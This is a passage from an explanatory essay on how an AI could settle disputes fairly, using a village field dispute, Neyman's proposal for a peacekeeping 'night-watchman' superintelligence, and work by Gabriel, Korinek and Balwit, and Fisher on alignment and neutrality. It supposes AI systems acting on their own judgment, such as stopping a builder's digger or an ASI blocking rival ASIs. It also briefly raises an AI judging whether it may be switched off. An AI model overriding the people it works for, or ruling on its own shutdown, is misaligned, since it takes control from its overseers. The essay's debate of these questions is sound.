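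| Lottery | Everyone who gets a ticket | With no prior right, or with tickets that reflect one | Those on the tickets |
| Taking turns | Everyone on the rota | With whoever goes first | Uses that leave the thing fit for the next person |
| Keeping the status quo | In practice, people who are content with it | With how things stood on a chosen date | One, unless everybody agrees to change it |
| Reversible interim ruling | People who complain before the damage occurs | Often with the present situation | Only those that somebody can later undo |
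| Existing law and courts | People the law recognises and who can bring a case | With current titles and precedents | Remedies that the law provides |

Hearing both sides has the widest appeal. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued in *Justice Is Conflict* (1999) that people will never agree about the good. But all societies have to settle disputes, and he thought they could share the principle that each side deserves a hearing. People follow a similar procedure when they weigh reasons for and against a choice in their own minds, so Hampshire saw the principle as part of practical reasoning and not just a custom of liberal societies.

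Lawyers pair this principle with another. *An Impact Model of AI on the Principles of Justice* (2020) describes both as parts of "natural justice": everyone in a dispute should have the chance to state and defend their case, and nobody should be a judge in their own case. The second principle would limit a powerful AI considerably. It could hear the dispute over the field, but it shouldn't hear one about whether the villagers may switch it off, or one between the neighbour and a building company that the AI's developer owns.

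Hearings improve decisions even when the judge has firm views, because the judge may learn something. But the judge still needs some standard for deciding, and must also determine who the sides are. Besides the builder and the neighbour, there might be a young couple who hope to rent the house, or children who play in the grass. And people who believe that scripture has already settled a question may see no reason to hear the other side. Hampshire's best argument against them is that they, too, will want a hearing when somebody else is in charge.

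A lottery needs no reasons at the final stage, so it is attractive when the reasons are evenly balanced. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, draws on John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to something they can't divide, an equal chance is the closest they can get to equal shares. If the neighbour's forty years of walking in the field made their claim three times as strong as the builder's, a proportional lottery would give them a 75% chance. But deciding how much those forty years should count is most of the original dispute. Even tossing a fair coin involves judging that the two claims are equal or that nobody should try to compare them.

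Taking turns works well for softball and cricket but fails for the house, because a builder who gets the first month would leave nothing for the neighbour's turn. Equal time can also favour one group. If each sport gets two hours every second evening, that is enough to finish a softball game but often too short for a cricket match.

To keep the status quo, somebody has to decide what it is. Suppose the field is a meadow today but had a cottage on it until 1990, and the builder already has permission for another. The AI could describe the status quo as an open field or as a field with a right to build. Whichever it chooses, the person who benefits has little reason to negotiate.

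Courts face this difficulty whenever they need to preserve something until a trial. In *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), the House of Lords set out the approach English judges still generally follow. The judge asks whether there is a serious question to try, and whether money could later make up for a wrong decision in either direction. If that doesn't settle it, the judge considers which side would suffer more from an interim order, and may preserve the status quo if the harms are about equal. A person who obtains an order usually has to promise to pay the other side's losses if they lose at trial.

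An AI could do much the same. If a year's delay would cost the builder £500, while concrete would ruin the old meadow for decades, the AI should stop the digger until somebody with authority has decided. This seems right in most cases like this one. It requires the AI to think only that mistakes about meadows may be harder to correct, not that meadows are better than houses.

But reversibility isn't neutral either. Waiting can also do permanent harm, which we miss if we look only at the land and see building as the irreversible choice. A homeless family waiting to live in the house can't get back a winter spent in a tent. The neighbour may also be unable to promise the £500. And temporary orders can last a long time. If the builder's permission expires after three years and the case takes four, the neighbour wins even though nobody has decided the case.

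### Should an AI defer to the law?

Existing law already covers most of these details. It specifies who may complain, which documents count as evidence of ownership, and what happens while people wait for judgment. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues for putting law first in solving the alignment problem, whereas earlier writers had treated it mainly as a constraint from above. In the dispute over the field, the advantage of law is that the villagers can change it, appeal to it and predict much of what it requires, which they can't do with an AI's private theory of fairness.

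Deferring to the law means accepting whatever ethical assumptions it rests on. An American AI that deferred to the law in 1851 would have sent people who had escaped slavery back to their owners. The people who had escaped had almost no standing in court, so legal procedures gave them little chance to object. An AI could make exceptions for extreme injustice, but it would need an ethical view to recognise that injustice.

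The law also has gaps, and judges have to interpret it. AI developers have a similar problem when they train a model by having it compare possible answers with a list of written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that many of these principles are vague and some conflict. One public exercise produced a principle that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that developers shouldn't train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The paper suggests that training on the same list could have quite different results, depending on which model the developers start with.

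*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds that the people who compare answers during training differ in which principles they put first when principles conflict. Precedents, rankings of legal authority and appeals limit judges' discretion, but the paper finds nothing comparable in AI alignment. Annotators can in effect set precedents whenever they like, and outsiders can't easily see that they have. So even if an AI follows a public rule about fields, unknown annotators may have decided how it interprets that rule.

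*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests learning from unelected officials instead. People often accept public health decisions they disagree with because elected bodies indirectly oversee the officials who make them, and because those officials can give reasons that people can challenge. An AI that delayed the builder's work could explain why, name the council that gave it the authority, and tell the builder where to appeal. The ruling still wouldn't be neutral, but the losing side would have a way to correct it, provided the council or a court can overrule the AI.

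### A night watchman for the world

Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, applies several of these ideas to world politics in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. He imagines that countries such as the United States and China are racing to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, and that researchers know how to make it do what its designers intend. He proposes that the leading powers jointly build an ASI whose job is to keep the peace. The name "night-watchman" comes from Nozick's minimal state, which protects people from force and theft. Neyman's proposal concerns the first years after ASI arrives, unlike the plan to put an AI on every space probe.

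The night watchman would stop invasions, genocide and large bioterrorist attacks, but leave individual murders to the police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent anyone from building a rival ASI that could defeat it. People would then have time to decide larger matters, such as whether to form a world government and how to use the resources of space.

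This is close to neutrality of treatment, because the rule against invasion applies to every country. Its effects are unequal, since governments that like the present borders gain more than those that don't. This inequality is a weak objection to a ban on conquest, but Neyman also wants the night watchman to prevent permanent "lock-in", including authoritarian rule that AI makes impossible to remove. A government that considers its one-party system legitimate would regard this as interference in its internal affairs.

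The night watchman would also stop underhanded negotiating tactics. In Neyman's example, the United States threatens to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Most people would call this extortion, although drawing the pictures is lawful in the United States. But negotiators often threaten to do things they have a right to do, such as imposing a tariff or ending military aid. To decide which of these threats are underhanded, the night watchman needs a view of how countries ought to treat each other.

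#### Who decides the unclear cases?

Neyman expects some cases to be unclear and suggests that a group of people, AIs, or people with AI advisers interpret the rules, as a court does. Alternatively, the ASI might simulate a panel and do whatever its members would agree on. This could be fast, and no government could bribe the simulated members. But someone has to choose the panel and decide what evidence it sees and what happens if it splits. If the simulation were wrong, the real people might not be able to prove it, since the panel never met. The real panel should at least be able to review the most important rulings afterwards.

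Neyman's other suggestion is to do whatever would be a fair bargain between the world powers, in proportion to how much power they have, though he says this would need a better specification. A weighted version of Nash's rule shows what it could mean. Suppose two countries dispute a fishing ground worth 100 a year, neither gets anything without a deal, and one has nine times the power of the other. If x is the stronger country's share, the rule picks the x that makes this product as large as possible:

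x^0.9 × (100 − x)^0.1

The formula gives the stronger country 90 and the weaker country 10. With equal weights, each would get 50. The formula treats the two countries differently only because of their power, and it doesn't account for who has fished there or whose people depend on the fish.

Weighting by power also fits poorly with the night watchman's purpose. Once the night watchman has made war impossible, no country can use a large army to win a fishing ground. If the bargain still counts armies, the stronger country keeps benefiting from a threat it can no longer carry out. Counting only economic power would favour rich countries instead, and counting population would favour India and China. So the choice of weights will settle many disputes in advance, much as the choice of ξ does in Heitzig and Potham's formula.

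A commenter on the post raised a related problem. Today, war is the last resort when talks between countries fail. If the night watchman rules out war, negotiators need to know what replaces it. The commenter suggests existing property rights, but these wouldn't help in space, as with the unclaimed galaxy. A power that expects to do better without the night watchman may refuse to join until this is settled, so the night watchman's founders might have to answer the hard questions they hoped to postpone.

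#### Compromises and vetoes

Neyman accepts that the founding powers may have to make ugly compromises. For example, the agreement might make an exception allowing China to invade Taiwan, because China wouldn't join otherwise. He says this would be sad but perhaps necessary. He compares the negotiations to those over the US Constitution, in which the states compromised on the slave trade and representation because they all wanted a union.

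The comparison also shows that such a deal can harm people who have no say in it. The Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and enslaved people had no part in agreeing to it. Taiwan's twenty-three million people might be in a similar position. Every major power could prefer the deal to having no night watchman, so the deal would pass a test like Gaus's if only major powers counted, but would fail if the people of Taiwan counted too.

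This isn't a decisive argument against the proposal. If the alternative were nuclear war, even many Taiwanese might prefer a flawed agreement. But then the case for the proposal is that it prevents something much worse, and that claim depends on judgements about whose losses matter and how large they are.

Neyman would let the world's major powers change the night watchman's duties, or retire it, by consensus. He wants the rules to avoid naming particular countries, since the United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years. That is sensible, but somebody would have to decide when a country has stopped being a major power, and that country could object. Such arrangements are also hard to undo. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block any amendment to the UN Charter, including one removing its own veto. Similarly, if the founding agreement allowed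 an invasion of Taiwan, removing that exception would need China's consent.

A consensus rule makes sense because it stops one government from turning the night watchman against the others, but it also makes the bad parts of the agreement as hard to change as the good ones. An agreement that expired after, say, ten years would require the powers to justify it again, though it could also restart the race to build an ASI if they failed to renew it.

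### Fair claims

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the correct moral theory. He discussed three ways to find such principles: identifying values that people around the world already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance; and combining their actual views by voting or a similar method.

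These methods could disagree about the field. Human rights documents protect property and housing in general but don't address this particular house. People who didn't know whether they would be the builder or the neighbour might choose a compromise. The villagers' actual votes might go against both. Gabriel's approach therefore needs a further reason for picking one method or combining them.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, a 2025 talk that became a paper with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) argued that it isn't enough for an AI to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither aim settles what it should do when several people have competing claims. He added that developers owe a justification to everyone the AI affects, and concluded that AI should follow principles that come out of fair processes.

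*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that such principles would set out what each party may reasonably claim from an AI, and could vary between practices and places. The builder, as the AI's user, could expect help with drawings and permits, while the neighbour, as a bystander, could expect it not to mislead the council about where the path runs. A village with a tradition of common grazing might adopt different principles from a new suburb.

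This improves on simple obedience because the neighbour has claims despite not being the AI's user. It also gives the elders who prize obedience a better answer than an appeal to autonomy would, since they may help write the principles. But the participants have to count as equals, and some of the elders may object to giving their daughter a vote. Any process must either give her a vote or deny her one, so it can't be neutral between her and those elders on that point.

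### Acting only where people agree

In *Aligned with Whom?*, the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit (2022) take a more cautious approach. They accept that no general method can combine everybody's preferences into a complete ranking. But most people may agree that A is better than both B and C, even if they can't agree about B and C. This gives a partial ordering, and they consider an AI socially aligned as long as it doesn't contradict that ordering.

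In the village, everyone may agree that either a house or a meadow is better than a feud that leaves the field unusable. The AI should therefore prevent the feud, but it has no instruction to choose between the house and the meadow. Korinek and Balwit say that in some such cases society agrees to let people choose freely, as when companies design new products. In others, any choice will be contentious, and governance has to resolve the conflict. They regard rights as a common way to write down a partial ordering, because rights protect certain freedoms and leave much else open.

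They also suggest that near-universal agreement could replace unanimity, so that a few people can't block a rule against discrimination. The result depends heavily on how much agreement is required. In the earlier vote, the villagers preferred the orchard to the meadow by 150 to 50, the meadow to the house by 140 to 60, and the house to the orchard by 110 to 90. If the AI requires 90% agreement, it can't rank any of them. If it requires two-thirds, it can rank the orchard above the meadow and the meadow above the house. It would then infer that the orchard ranks above the house, although most villagers prefer the house.

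Near-universal agreement can also leave out a small minority's interests. If 190 of the 200 villagers want to build on a place that is sacred to the other ten, a 95% threshold lets them. A stricter threshold would protect the ten but would also let ten bigots block equal treatment. Korinek and Balwit avoid this problem by choosing examples in which the majority is clearly right. An AI that considered only how many people were on each side couldn't distinguish the ten villagers from the ten bigots.

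They add that larger groups usually agree about less, so an AI that answered to the whole world would have fewer instructions than one that answered to a village. This makes the approach a good safeguard against an AI with grand plans of its own, but it helps least when people disagree and need a decision.

### Approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that AI systems can approximate political neutrality but never achieve it. The idea of neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility. The political centre is itself a position, and doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also hard to check, because a policy's results are uncertain and nobody can be sure of another person's intentions. AI adds technical problems, because developers train models on text and ratings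 from people with political views.

They borrow from Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to get closer to it. Suppose a villager asks a chatbot whether to vote for the house. The chatbot could refuse to answer, avoid the question by saying how large the field is, present every reasonable view, or give its own opinion with a warning about its bias. Each method has drawbacks. Refusing can keep people from learning their rights, and presenting every reasonable view requires deciding which views are reasonable.

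Some of the methods conflict. Under what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality, a model gives roughly the same answer whatever it knows about the person asking, so the villagers would all hear the same arguments. Under reflective neutrality, each person uses a model that shares their bias, so each villager would hear mostly their own opinions. If there is no neutral point, it's unclear how anyone could measure which method comes closer to it. The idea works better as a list of particular kinds of favouritism to remove. A developer can test whether a chatbot will argue for the house but refuses to argue for the meadow, and fix this without settling what perfect neutrality would be.

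These methods suit conversation better than controlling a digger. A chatbot can give the best case for each side in the same answer, but an AI guarding the field has to let the digger through or stop it. It can still state its bias openly. Before the village meets, it could announce that it will keep the field open until the council decides, and that this favours the neighbour in the meantime. The builder could then challenge that starting point and ask the council to change it.
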